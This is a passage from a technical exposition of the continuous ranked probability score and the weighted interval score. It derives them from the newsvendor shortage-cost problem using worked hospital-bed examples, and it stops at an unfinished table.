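# The continuous ranked probability score and the weighted interval score: how both score a forecast by the cost of shortage

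## Forecast distributions, quantiles and scores

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the weighted interval score (WIS) grade forecasts that give probabilities for a numerical quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or next week's hospital admissions. Each compares the forecast with the value that later occurs and returns one number in the units of the quantity, with lower scores being better. The CRPS is the most popular score for such quantities in meteorology, according to Waghmare and Ziegel's review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Epidemiologists adopted the WIS during the COVID-19 pandemic, when forecasting teams reported a short list of values instead of a complete set of probabilities. Both scores are averages of one simple loss, the loss to anyone who must decide how much of something to stock before knowing the demand for it.

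A hospital planner must choose the number of beds for a day next week before knowing how many patients will arrive, and each patient takes one bed. With too few beds, the hospital turns patients away, and with too many, it pays staff for empty beds.

### The forecast distribution and its quantiles

A forecast of "100 admissions" does not help the planner much, since the right number of beds depends on how far admissions might exceed 100. A forecast distribution gives probabilities for all possible values. It is usually written as the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or less. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, then F(100) = 0.5 and F(120) = 0.84, so 120 beds would suffice with probability 0.84. Admissions are whole numbers, but at this size the smooth curve is close enough.

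More often the planner starts from the other end and wants the number of beds that suffices with probability 0.9. That number is the quantile at level 0.9. In general the quantile at level τ, where τ is any number between 0 and 1, is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ. For the forecast above some of the quantiles are:

| Level τ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
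|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile (beds) | 53.5 | 74.4 | 86.5 | 100 | 113.5 | 125.6 | 146.5 |

The quantile at level 0.5 is the median. Two quantiles whose levels are equally far from 0 and 1 make a central prediction interval. The central 80% interval runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile, here from 74.4 to 125.6 beds, and leaves probability 0.1 on each side. The range from zero to the 0.8 quantile also holds 80% of the probability, but it is not central. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) uses only central intervals, so that each interval corresponds to two known quantiles. Its example is the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States from many teams. The Hub asks each team for a median and eleven central intervals, from 10% to 98%, which makes 23 quantiles.

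### Calibration and sharpness

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the paper on a software package for scoring forecasts, states that the forecast F should ideally equal G, the true distribution from which the day's admissions come. But nobody observes G. The planner sees only one number drawn from it, the day's actual admissions, y.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore examine two properties that do not require G. Calibration is agreement between the forecasts and the outcomes over many occasions. Admissions should exceed the 0.9 quantile on about one day in ten and fall inside the central 80% interval on about eight days in ten. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. An 80% interval 20 beds wide is sharper than one 51 beds wide. They recommend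 making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

The usual check of calibration uses F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome of y or lower. Under the forecast above, a day with 120 admissions gives 0.84. Over many days, calibrated forecasts give values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram usually means the forecasts are too narrow, because outcomes fall in the tails too often. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

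A forecaster can produce a nearly flat histogram without issuing the true distribution. Gneiting and his co-authors showed this in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and issued the true distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and issued the same long-run distribution every time, like a planner who uses the all-year record of admissions for every day of the year. A third, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, issued a wrong distribution in every round. At random, it put the centre half a unit too high or half a unit too low, or kept the centre and made the variance too large. All three produced nearly flat histograms, and their intervals covered the outcomes about as often as they should.

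| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |

These forecasts differ only in width. Even so, the sharpest calibrated forecast is not always the best. Gneiting and his co-authors also built a two-round example in which the forecasts satisfy their condition for a flat histogram but are sharper than the truth. A stricter notion of calibration, called autocalibration, removes this problem. Forecasts are autocalibrated if, on the occasions when the forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that the sharper of two autocalibrated forecasts also has the better expected score.

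"Calibration" also has a looser sense in some machine-learning papers. In work on conformal prediction, a method that builds intervals with a guaranteed hit rate, the word refers to that overall rate. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration of the whole distribution.

### What a score does

A scoring rule, or score, takes a forecast distribution F and an outcome y and returns a number S(F, y). It is useful for ranking forecasters because it covers both calibration and sharpness. Here a score is a penalty, so lower is better, as in most recent work. Several older papers, including an influential one by Gneiting and Raftery, use the opposite sign, so anyone reading a published table should check the direction first.

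A single day's score is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose that admissions really follow the normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and that a rival forecaster issues the same curve centred at 130. The rival gets the better score whenever more than 115 patients arrive, because its centre is then nearer to the outcome. This happens on about 23% of days. Forecasters compare averages because the average score settles near its expected value over a few hundred days.

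Forecasters' average scores should be compared over the same occasions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different sets of occasions confuse the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the days, so a planner who forecast only quiet summer weeks will look better than one who also forecast the winter. Averages can also hide where the errors arise. For epidemic forecasts, Bracher and his co-authors note that large states and busy weeks dominate average scores like the CRPS and WIS, and that longer forecast horizons can too, so they suggest also averaging separately by horizon. Analysts most often use the Diebold-Mariano test to judge whether a gap between two averages is more than chance, but it has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many places with correlated errors.

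### Proper and improper scores

S(F, G) is the expected score of the forecast F when the outcomes come from G. A score is proper if S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes G therefore cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything else, and under a strictly proper score, doing so makes it worse.

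Some scores are proper but not strictly proper. If the score is the distance between the forecast's median and the outcome, the true distribution achieves the best possible expected score, but so does every other distribution with the same median, however unrealistic its tails.

Improper scores can look perfectly sensible. Let the planner give only the probability r that more than 90 patients will arrive, and let the penalty be the distance between r and what happens, counting 1 if more than 90 arrive and 0 if not. The planner believes the forecast above, which puts that probability at 0.69. The expected penalty for reporting r is

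0.69 × (1 − r) + 0.31 × r = 0.69 − 0.38r,

which keeps falling as r rises. The honest report of 0.69 has an expected penalty of 0.43, while a false report of complete certainty, r = 1, has 0.31. Squaring the distance repairs the fault: the expected penalty is then 0.21 for the honest report and 0.31 for the false one, and the honest report is the unique best. This squared penalty is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950.

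Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score, which is the height of the forecast's density curve at the observed value, can reward overconfidence in real forecasts. They took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model, and turned each into a normal distribution around the average of the runs. The standard deviation was the spread among the runs times a factor, the same for all forecasts, and they looked for the factor that gave the best result under each score. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 0.05 under the linear score, so a forecaster who followed the linear score would have reported a standard deviation one-twentieth of the spread among the runs.

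Converting a proper score into a skill score also generally makes it improper. A skill score rescales a forecaster's average score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The gain from misreporting may be small in practice. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

A proper score guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. In practice all forecasts are imperfect, and different proper scores can rank them differently. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that even unlimited data will not remove this disagreement. The choice between proper scores therefore depends on which errors matter to the user.

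### The log score

The usual standard of comparison is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave the observed value. For counts, the probability of the observed count replaces the density. The log score is strictly proper, and choosing a model by it amounts to maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting distributions to data. In the simulation above, it ranked the three forecasters correctly, with averages of 1.41 for the true distribution, 1.52 for Hamill's forecaster and 1.75 for the climatological one.

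The log score depends only on the forecast's density at the observed value. For the planner's distribution it is 3.9 if 100 patients arrive, 5.9 if 140 arrive and 11.9 if 180 arrive. It is infinite for a forecast that gave the observed value no probability. FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, therefore capped the penalty at 10, but the capped score is no longer proper.

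The log score cannot be computed from a list of quantiles alone. The list fixes how much probability lies between one quantile and the next, but not how that probability is distributed within the gap. An analyst could fill the inner gaps with some reasonable curve, but there is nothing to interpolate beyond the last quantile. Suppose two forecasters submit the same list, which ends with 146.5 beds at level 0.99. One forecast spreads the remaining 1% of probability evenly over the next 10 beds, the other over the next 1,000. If 150 patients arrive, their log scores are 6.9 and 11.5. If 160 arrive, the first forecast's score is infinite and the second's is still 11.5.

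An analyst can't drop such days as rare exceptions either. Bracher and his co-authors point out that a perfectly calibrated model for more than 50 states and territories will have about one outcome a week outside its 98% interval, and those outcomes strongly affect an average log score.

### Origins of the interval score, the CRPS and the WIS

Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval, to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. (Dunsmore's title, *A Bayesian approach to calibration*, uses "calibration" in another sense; the article belongs to the literature on inverse regression, which Williford, Carter and Field reviewed in 1979 in *A further look at the Bayesian approach to calibration*.) James Matheson and Robert Winkler introduced the CRPS in a 1973 working paper, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*,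 and published their results in 1976 as *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. They applied the squared penalty to the yes-or-no forecast "the value will be u or less" and added up the results over every u. The working paper also builds a second family of scores from the "newsboy problem" of how many papers to order before knowing how many will sell, which has the same form as the hospital planner's problem. Bracher and his co-authors proposed the WIS in 2020 for the COVID-19 forecasts that teams were reporting as quantiles. They did not claim a new principle, and noted that a 2014 energy forecasting competition had already used a score equal to exactly half the WIS.

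## Scoring one quantile by the cost of a shortage

The newsboy problem in Matheson and Winkler's working paper is now usually called the newsvendor problem. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* describes a street seller who buys papers each morning at the wholesale price and sells them at a higher one. At the end of the day, the seller scraps leftover papers or returns them for less than they cost. The seller can order only once.

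Suppose likewise that each hospital bed costs C and each patient without a bed costs L, where L is larger than C, since otherwise it would be cheapest to stock nothing. A planner who stocks x beds and then faces a demand of y pays

Cx + L(y − x)+

where (y − x)+ is the shortage, equal to y − x when demand exceeds the stock and to zero when the stock suffices. For the newspaper seller, C is the wholesale price and L is the retail price, because each missing paper loses a sale. In the hospital, let C = 1 and L = 10.

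### The best stock is a quantile

The planner does not know y, so the sensible aim is the lowest expected cost under the forecast F. One more bed on top of x costs C whatever happens. It saves L only if demand exceeds x, which has probability 1 − F(x). The extra bed is therefore worth buying as long as L(1 − F(x)) is larger than C. For the forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the figures are:

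| Beds stocked | Probability of a shortage | Expected saving from one more bed | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 179.8 |
| 110 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 149.6 |
| 120 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 136.7 |
| 125.6 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 135.1 |
| 130 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 135.9 |
| 140 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 141.7 |

A planner who stocked the "best guess" of 100 beds would pay about a third more on average than one who stocked 125.6.

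Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, give the same argument in calculus, for a demand with density f. The expected shortage is

E(Y − x)+ = ∫ (y − x) f(y) dy, taken over all y above x.

Raising x slightly changes this integral in two places. Every shortage inside it shrinks at rate 1, which contributes −∫ f(y) dy over all y above x, or −(1 − F(x)). The lower limit also moves, but the shortage at that limit is x − x = 0, so the move contributes nothing. The expected cost Cx + L E(Y − x)+ therefore has the derivative

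C − L(1 − F(x)),

which is zero when F(x) = 1 − C/L. The derivative can only rise as x grows, because F does, so this point is a minimum. The best stock is the quantile at level τ = 1 − C/L. With C = 1 and L = 10 the level is 0.9, and the planner should stock 125.6 beds.

Only the ratio of L to C matters for the level, so every level corresponds to a particular kind of buyer:

| Level τ | Cost of a missing unit, as a multiple of the unit's price (L/C) | Best stock under the planner's forecast |
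|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 53.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 86.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 125.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 146.5 |

The table also helps readers judge which buyers a published evaluation suits. An evaluation at level 0.99 suits a buyer for whom a missing unit costs a hundred times the price of a unit, and an evaluation of medians suits a buyer for whom it costs twice the price. The CRPS and the WIS average over many such buyers.

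Inventory research usually states the costs differently. Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, assign one cost to each missing unit and another to each leftover unit, and the best level is the first cost divided by the sum of both. This is the same rule, because a leftover unit wastes C and a missing unit costs L − C, the loss minus the price the buyer saved. The sum is L, and (L − C)/L = 1 − C/L. Using two costs is easier when leftovers have some value. A seller who pays 0.60 for a paper and sells it for 1.00 loses 0.40 on each missing paper and 0.60 on each leftover, so the level is 0.4. If the wholesaler takes papers back for 0.20, the loss on a leftover falls to 0.40, the level rises to 0.5, and the seller should stock the median.

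### When the distribution has jumps or flat parts

The calculus above assumes a density. If F has jumps, there may be no x at which F(x) is exactly τ. Suppose that a small hospital expects 100 patients with probability 0.6, 120 with probability 0.25, and 150 with probability 0.15, the chance that a neighbouring hospital closes. Then F is 0.85 from 120 up to 150, where it jumps to 1, so it never equals 0.9. Between 120 and 150, each extra bed costs 1 and saves 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 on average, so it is worth buying. Beyond 150, an extra bed saves nothing. The best stock is therefore 150, the smallest number at which F is at least 0.9.

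If the last two probabilities are instead 0.3 and 0.1, F equals 0.9 from 120 up to 150, and each extra bed in that range costs 1 and saves 1. Every stock from 120 to 150 therefore has the same expected cost and is a 0.9 quantile. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) gives a condition that covers all these cases. A stock x is a best stock if the probability of a demand below x is at most τ and the probability of a demand of x or less is at least τ. Chen and Ma take the smallest such x.

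This affects scoring slightly. Two forecasters who agree on the whole distribution could report 120 and 150 as their 0.9 quantiles. Both would be right and have the same expected score, but their scores on any given day would differ.

### The buyer's regret is the quantile loss

A planner who somehow knew the demand in advance would stock exactly y beds and pay Cy. The difference between what the actual planner pays and this ideal cost is the planner's regret:

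Cx + L(y − x)+ − Cy.

If demand exceeds the stock, the regret is L(y − x) − C(y − x) = (L − C)(y − x). If the stock suffices, it is C(x − y). Since τ = 1 − C/L, L − C is the same as Lτ, and C is the same as L(1 − τ). The regret is therefore

- Lτ(y − x) when y is above x,
- L(1 − τ)(x − y) when y is at or below x.

Apart from the factor L, this is the quantile loss ρ, which is the distance between the outcome and the quantile, multiplied by τ when the outcome is above the quantile and by 1 − τ when it is below. The quantile loss of a forecast is therefore the regret, in units of L, of a buyer who relied on that forecast.

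Suppose a rival forecaster's 0.9 quantile is 120 beds, and the planner stocks that many.

| Demand | Cost with 120 beds | Cost with demand known | Regret | L × quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 120 + 10 × 30 = 420 | 150 | 270 | 10 × 0.9 × 30 = 270 |
| 100 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 10 × 0.1 × 20 = 20 |

Each missing bed costs nine times as much as each spare bed. The quantile losses are 27 and 2 beds. The quantile score, scaled to match the CRPS, is twice the loss, or 54 and 4 beds. Some authors don't double the loss, so a reader should check the factor before comparing figures from two publications.

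Subtracting Cy does not affect the comparison between forecasters, because Cy depends only on the demand, which is the same for all of them. It gives a perfect forecast a score of zero and keeps a forecast from scoring worse merely because the hospital needed more beds that day.

The expected quantile loss is lowest at the true quantile because the expected cost is lowest there. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces this fact to decision theory textbooks from the 1960s. A score with this property is called consistent; the corresponding term for scores of a whole distribution is proper. Jose and Winkler (2009), in *Evaluating Quantile Assessments*, showed that scores designed for probabilities give forecasters the wrong incentives when they report quantiles, and recommended instead a linear family of scores tied to a realistic decision.

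Gneiting's paper also has a simulation of what goes wrong when the score does not match the request. Forecasters had to predict the value of a volatile asset on each of 100,000 days. One knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean each day, while another, the "pessimist", always reported 0.05. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The absolute error is the quantile score at level 0.5, so it rewards the median, and in this simulation the true median was less than half the true mean. A forecaster who reported the median scored 0.86. An organiser who wants quantiles should name the level before the forecasts come in.

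### What the best forecast still costs

Even a planner who knows the true distribution of demand has some regret, because they still don't know what the demand will be.

Let q be the true quantile at level τ and let T be the average demand on the worst 1 − τ share of days. With τ = 0.9, T is the average over the busiest tenth of days. The planner pays Cq for beds. Shortages arise only on the busiest days, and their average size on those days is T − q. Averaged over all days, the shortage is therefore (1 − τ)(T − q), and it costs L(1 − τ)(T − q). But L(1 − τ) is C, so the average bill for shortages is C(T − q), and the total is

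Cq + C(T − q) = CT.

So the planner's average cost is what it would cost to buy T beds with no shortages ever. Someone who knew each day's demand in advance would pay C times the overall mean. The difference, C(T − mean), is the average price of not knowing, and dividing it by L gives the smallest possible expected quantile loss:

(1 − τ)(T − mean).

For the planner's forecast T is 135.1, so the lowest expected cost in the first table was 135.1. The average regret is 35.1 a day, and the smallest expected quantile loss is 0.1 × 35.1 = 3.51 beds. If the standard deviation of demand were 10 instead of 20, this minimum would be half as large. No forecasting skill can remove this part of the average loss, which grows with the gap between ordinary days and the worst ones.

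In finance, T is called the conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall. In optimisation it is also called the superquantile, as in the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022). When F has jumps, the worst tenth may include only part of the probability at a single value. T can be defined equivalently as the average of all the quantiles at levels above τ, which removes the ambiguity.

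Although T is the lowest value of the buyer's expected cost (taking C as 1), no score can elicit T by itself. Gneiting proved this with an argument that goes back to Kent Osband's work in 1985. For example, consider T for the worst tenth of outcomes. If demand is certain to be 100, T is 100. If demand is 110 with probability 0.05 and 90 otherwise, the worst tenth is half 110s and half 90s, and T is again 100. Suppose the true T were always the unique best report under some score. Then 100 would be the best report under either distribution. If a coin toss decides which distribution applies, the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores under the two, so the best report would still be 100. But the worst tenth of the combined distribution consists of 110s with probability 0.025 and 100s with probability 0.075, so T is 102.5, and no such score can exist. In 2016 Fissler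 and Ziegel found scores that work when a quantile and its tail mean are reported together.

### Estimating a quantile from data

So far the planner has had a forecast. With only past records, the planner can look for the stock that would have cost least over those days. Take ten days with demands of

78, 85, 91, 96, 99, 103, 108, 114, 121 and 139,

and suppose a missing bed costs four times the price of a bed, so that the level is 0.75. Raising the stock by one bed adds 0.25 to the loss for each day on which the stock already sufficed, and takes off 0.75 for each day on which it fell short. The change pays until three quarters of the days are covered. The total quantile loss is 61.5 with 108 beds, 58.5 with 114 and 62.0 with 121. The best choice is 114, the 0.75 quantile of the ten values. Minimising the squared error instead would have given their mean, 103.4.

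Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett built quantile regression on this fact in 1978. The analyst fits a formula, such as a + b × (last week's admissions), in place of a single number x for all days, and chooses a and b to minimize the total quantile loss. About three quarters of the days then fall on or below the fitted line. The method does not assume that demand follows a normal or any other named distribution, and repeating it at several levels gives a list of quantiles. The lines for two levels can cross, putting the 0.8 quantile above the 0.9 quantile on some days, and the analyst has to prevent or repair this.

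How much does the planner lose by relying on a sample? Chen and Ma start from a formula for the excess. If the planner stocks x when the true quantile is q, the expected quantile loss exceeds its minimum by

∫ (τ − F(z)) dz, taken from x to q.

The expected excess is the area between the curve F and the horizontal line at height τ, from q to the chosen stock. Stocking 120 beds instead of 125.6 adds 0.16 beds to the minimum of 3.51. Near q the area is roughly a triangle whose height is the error in the probability and whose base is the error in the stock. With n past days, both errors usually shrink like 1/√n, so the area shrinks like 1/n, and four times as many days cut the expected excess to about a quarter. If F is almost flat near level τ, a small error in the probability can cause a large error in the stock, and the base of the triangle then shrinks more slowly or not at all. Chen and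 Ma show that every rate between 1/√n and 1/n can occur.

The formula also shows why quantile losses often distinguish poorly between good forecasters. The excess is tiny near the true quantile, while the loss may be 2 beds on one day and 27 on another.

More simply, past records can mislead because they leave out unmet demand. A shop that sells out records only what it sold, and a hospital with 120 beds may record 120 admissions on a day when 150 patients came. Kumar and Mouchtaki study how much a buyer can learn from such records. If past stocks never exceeded some limit, more records of the same kind cannot reveal the demand above it. In one of their comparisons, the buyer has 50 past days and uses the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard correction for hidden values from survival analysis. Replacing one of those days with a day of fully observed demand cut the worst-case regret by about 23.5%,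 and replacing five cut it by about 61%. The outcome y used to score a forecast can have the same problem. If the hospital's 0.9 quantile was 120, its loss is zero against the 120 recorded admissions but 27 against the 150 patients who came.

### Other scores that a true quantile minimises

The quantile loss is not the only consistent score for a quantile. Suppose g is an increasing function, and apply it to both the forecast and the outcome before computing the loss:

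- τ(g(y) − g(x)) when y is above x,
- (1 − τ)(g(x) − g(y)) when y is at or below x.

An increasing function preserves the order of values, so if demand is at or below 125.6 with probability 0.9, then g(demand) is at or below g(125.6) with the same probability. The true quantile therefore still has the best expected score. Gneiting credits Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) with the converse, that under mild conditions any score that the true quantile minimises for every distribution has this form. If g is flat somewhere, other reports may tie with the true quantile for the best expected score.

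Gneiting, in *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors*, gives wind farms as a case where g should not be a straight line. The forecast is for wind speed, but the farm sells power, which rises with the cube of the speed until the turbines reach their limit. If the forecast is too low, the farm has surplus power that it can sell only at a loss, and if it is too high, the farm must buy the missing power on the spot market. Both costs are proportional to the error in power, so g is the cube of the speed up to the limit and constant beyond it. The best forecast is still a quantile of wind speed, at a level that depends on the two prices.

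In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) break every score in this family into yes-or-no decisions, here whether to buy bed number θ. The planner is charged 1 − τ for a bed that was bought but not needed, τ for a bed that was needed but not bought, and nothing otherwise. If τ is 0.9, stock is 120 and demand is 150, beds 121 to 150 are each charged 0.9, and the total of 27 is the quantile loss. Other members of the family add up the same charges but weight some beds more than others, and g(θ) is the running total of the weights. The ordinary quantile loss gives every bed the same weight, which corresponds to constant unit costs, where the 150th bed costs as much to buy, and as much to lack, as the first.

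The choice of g can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose they report 0.9 quantiles of admissions for a city and a town, and 1,000 patients then arrive in the city and 20 in the town.

| Forecaster | City | Town | Total quantile loss | Total loss with g = logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,050 | 40 | 7.0 | 0.074 |
| B | 1,100 | 22 | 10.2 | 0.019 |

When errors are measured in beds, A's smaller error in the city outweighs everything else. With the logarithm, only relative errors count, and A's forecast for the town was twice the outcome. Each ranking is right for some buyer. Ehm and colleagues plot each forecaster's average charge for every θ, in what they call a Murphy diagram, to see whether a ranking depends on g. A forecaster whose curve is never above the other's does at least as well under every score in the family.

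All these scores assume that the ratio of L to C is the same for every unit, even if the costs themselves vary. Real costs may not meet this assumption. Suppose the hospital can staff 130 beds at a cost of 1 each and must hire agency nurses for any more, at 3 each, while a missing bed still costs 10. Under a forecast with mean 115 and standard deviation 20, the next bed after 130 would save 2.3 on average, which is more than 1 but less than 3, so the planner should stop at 130, the 0.77 quantile of this forecast. Under the earlier forecast with mean 100, the best stock was the 0.9 quantile, 125.6, and the agency price would not change it because it is below 130. The best quantile level depends on the forecast, so the quantile loss at any one fixed level would misstate this hospital's costs.

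## From one quantile to the whole distribution: the CRPS

The quantile loss checks one number from a forecast, for one kind of buyer. Other buyers need other quantiles of the same forecast, and the person scoring it often knows nobody's costs. The CRPS covers all these buyers by averaging the quantile score, which is twice the quantile loss, over every level from 0 to 1. It has three equal forms:

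- **Over levels:** ∫ 2ρ dτ, taken from 0 to 1, where ρ is the quantile loss of the forecast's quantile at level τ.
- **Over values:** ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, taken over all values x, where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is x or less and 0 otherwise.
- **From draws:** E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast and E stands for the average.

*CRPS Learning* (2021) points out that the form over levels suits methods such as quantile regression, because the analyst can handle one quantile at a time. Most publications define the CRPS by the form over values. In it, F is the forecast's curve, and 1{y ≤ x} is the curve of someone who knew the outcome y, which jumps from 0 to 1 at y. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves. The form with draws is the easiest to put into words. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), which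 uses the CRPS to score economic theories' predictions, describes it as the expected error of a draw, less half of the forecast's spread.

### Why the three forms agree

As the previous section showed, a buyer's quantile loss is the sum of charges for single beds, τ for each missing bed and 1 − τ for each spare one. The form over levels adds up each buyer's charges over all beds and then averages over the buyers. We get the same total if we first average what the buyers pay for one bed, at position x, and then add up these averages over all beds.

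The buyer at level τ stocks the forecast's τ-quantile, so they own bed x only if that quantile is above x, which means τ is above F(x).

- If demand is above x, a patient needs the bed. The buyers with levels up to F(x) lack it, and each pays τ. Adding up τ from 0 to F(x) gives F(x)²/2.
- If demand is x or less, nobody needs the bed. The buyers with levels above F(x) own it anyway, and each pays 1 − τ. Adding up 1 − τ from F(x) to 1 gives (1 − F(x))²/2.

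The quantile score is twice the loss, so bed x contributes F(x)² if it lies below the demand and (1 − F(x))² otherwise. Both equal (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})², and adding over all beds gives the CRPS as an integral over values. The total is the same whether we add over beds or buyers first, because no charge is negative. Ehm and colleagues write the CRPS as this double sum over beds and buyers. *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables* (Laio and Tamea, 2007) starts from a buyer's costs and reaches the same result by a change of variable and an integration by parts, for forecasts that have a density.

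The form with draws follows from a fact about distances. The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of values that separates them. The average distance between a draw X and the outcome y is therefore the probability that x separates X from y, added up over all x. If x is below y, it separates them when X is at or below x, which has probability F(x). If x is at or above y, the probability is 1 − F(x). Two independent draws lie on opposite sides of x with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)), and half of that is F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting gives

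- F(x) − F(x)(1 − F(x)) = F(x)² for x below y,
- (1 − F(x)) − F(x)(1 − F(x)) = (1 − F(x))² for x at or above y,

which are the same two squares as before. This last form needs a forecast with a finite mean. If the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, both averages are infinite and their difference has no meaning, although the integral over values may still be finite.

### One forecast scored by all three routes

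Suppose that a forecaster considers every demand between 0 and 100 beds equally likely, and that the demand turns out to be 80.

The CRPS can be computed by integrating the quantile score over levels. The quantile at level τ is 100τ. Buyers at levels below 0.8 stock too little, and their quantile score is 2τ(80 − 100τ), which integrates to 17.07 from 0 to 0.8. Buyers at higher levels stock too much, and their score is 2(1 − τ)(100τ − 80), which integrates to 0.27 from 0.8 to 1. The total is 17.33.

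The second calculation integrates over values, with F(x) = x/100. The integral of (x/100)² from 0 to 80 is 80³/30,000, or 17.07, which is the charge for missing beds. The integral of (1 − x/100)² from 80 to 100 is 20³/30,000, or 0.27, which is the charge for spare beds. Both charges are the same as in the first calculation.

*From draws.* A draw falls below 80 with probability 0.8, at an average distance of 40, and above 80 with probability 0.2, at an average distance of 10. The average distance is therefore 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34. Two draws between 0 and 100 are 33.33 apart on average, and subtracting half of that from 34 again gives 17.33.

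For any forecast that is uniform between a and b, the score of an outcome inside that range is

((y − a)³ + (b − y)³) / (3(b − a)²),

and for an outcome outside the range it is the distance to the nearer end plus a third of the range's width. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) gives this formula in its study of how to test experts' forecasts. With a demand of 130 the example would score 30 + 33.33 = 63.33, and each further patient would add exactly 1.

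### The formula for a normal forecast

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ be the number of standard deviations between the outcome and the mean. Then

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The first two terms are the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and 1/√π is half the average distance between two draws, all in units of σ. For the planner's forecast, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the scores are:

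| Patients who arrive | 100 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS (beds) | 4.7 | 12.0 | 29.1 | 68.7 |

The score is 4.7 beds even when the outcome equals the mean, because the forecast also gave probability to other values. When the outcome is far from the mean, the score is very nearly the distance between them minus 11.3 beds (0.56σ).

### The average regret of a crowd of buyers

The form over levels has an exact meaning in money. Suppose that all buyers lose 2 for each missing unit, and that the prices they pay per unit are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A buyer with price C stocks the quantile at level 1 − C/2, so the buyers' levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer's regret is the loss per missing unit times the quantile loss, and with a loss of 2 that is the quantile score. The CRPS is therefore the average regret of these buyers. Five of them, using the uniform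 forecast on the day with a demand of 80, would fare as follows:

| Price of a bed | Level | Beds stocked | Cost | Cost with demand known | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 90 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 70 | 62 | 48 | 14 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 110 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.4 | 0.3 | 30 | 142 | 112 | 30 |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 158 | 144 | 14 |

These five have an average regret of 18. Including every price between 0 and 2 brings the average to 17.33.

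The hydrologists Laio and Tamea doubt that this crowd resembles the people who use flood forecasts. For half of its members, protection costs more than half of the loss it would prevent, whereas flood losses are usually far greater than the cost of protection. In the uniform example, that half of the crowd accounts for 11.67 of the 17.33. Laio and Tamea therefore prefer to plot the average regret against the ratio of cost to loss and look at the relevant range, which for floods is the low ratios.

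The crowd also embodies a second assumption, that everyone loses the same amount per missing unit and only the price varies. One could equally fix the price and let the loss vary. If every bed costs 1, the buyer at level τ loses 1/(1 − τ) per missing bed, and their regret is the quantile loss divided by 1 − τ. With buyers still spread evenly over the levels, the average regret then gives level τ a weight of 1/(1 − τ):

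| Level τ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
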